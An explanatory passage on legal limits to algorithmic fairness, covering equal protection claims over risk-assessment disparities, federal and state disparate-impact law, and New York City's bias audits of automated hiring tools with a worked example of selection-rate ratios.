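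A claim against a public body under the equal protection clause requires a discriminatory purpose, so the disparities ProPublica found would not alone have shown that Broward County violated the clause. The law also limits the remedies for a disparity. Hellman concludes that an algorithm may not use different thresholds for Black and white people, the usual way to equalise error rates. She thinks it may use race to decide which other facts to consider, for example if unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones.

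In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The order weakened federal enforcement but did not change the 1991 statute in which Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, so workers could still sue their employers. States such as Illinois and California also had their own laws.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a bias audit before they screen candidates with automated tools. The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Employers must publish these ratios but do not have to explain them. The city's rules set no ratio at which a tool fails and do not require the auditor to check whether the selected candidates did the job well.

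If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. The gap may exist because a smaller share of the women held a licence that the job requires, or because the developer trained the tool on ratings from managers who undervalued women. The published ratio would be the same in both cases, but the employer would have a defence in the first and a serious problem in the second. A ratio of 1 does not show that a tool is fair either, since a tool could achieve it by choosing the best-qualified men and the same share of women at random.
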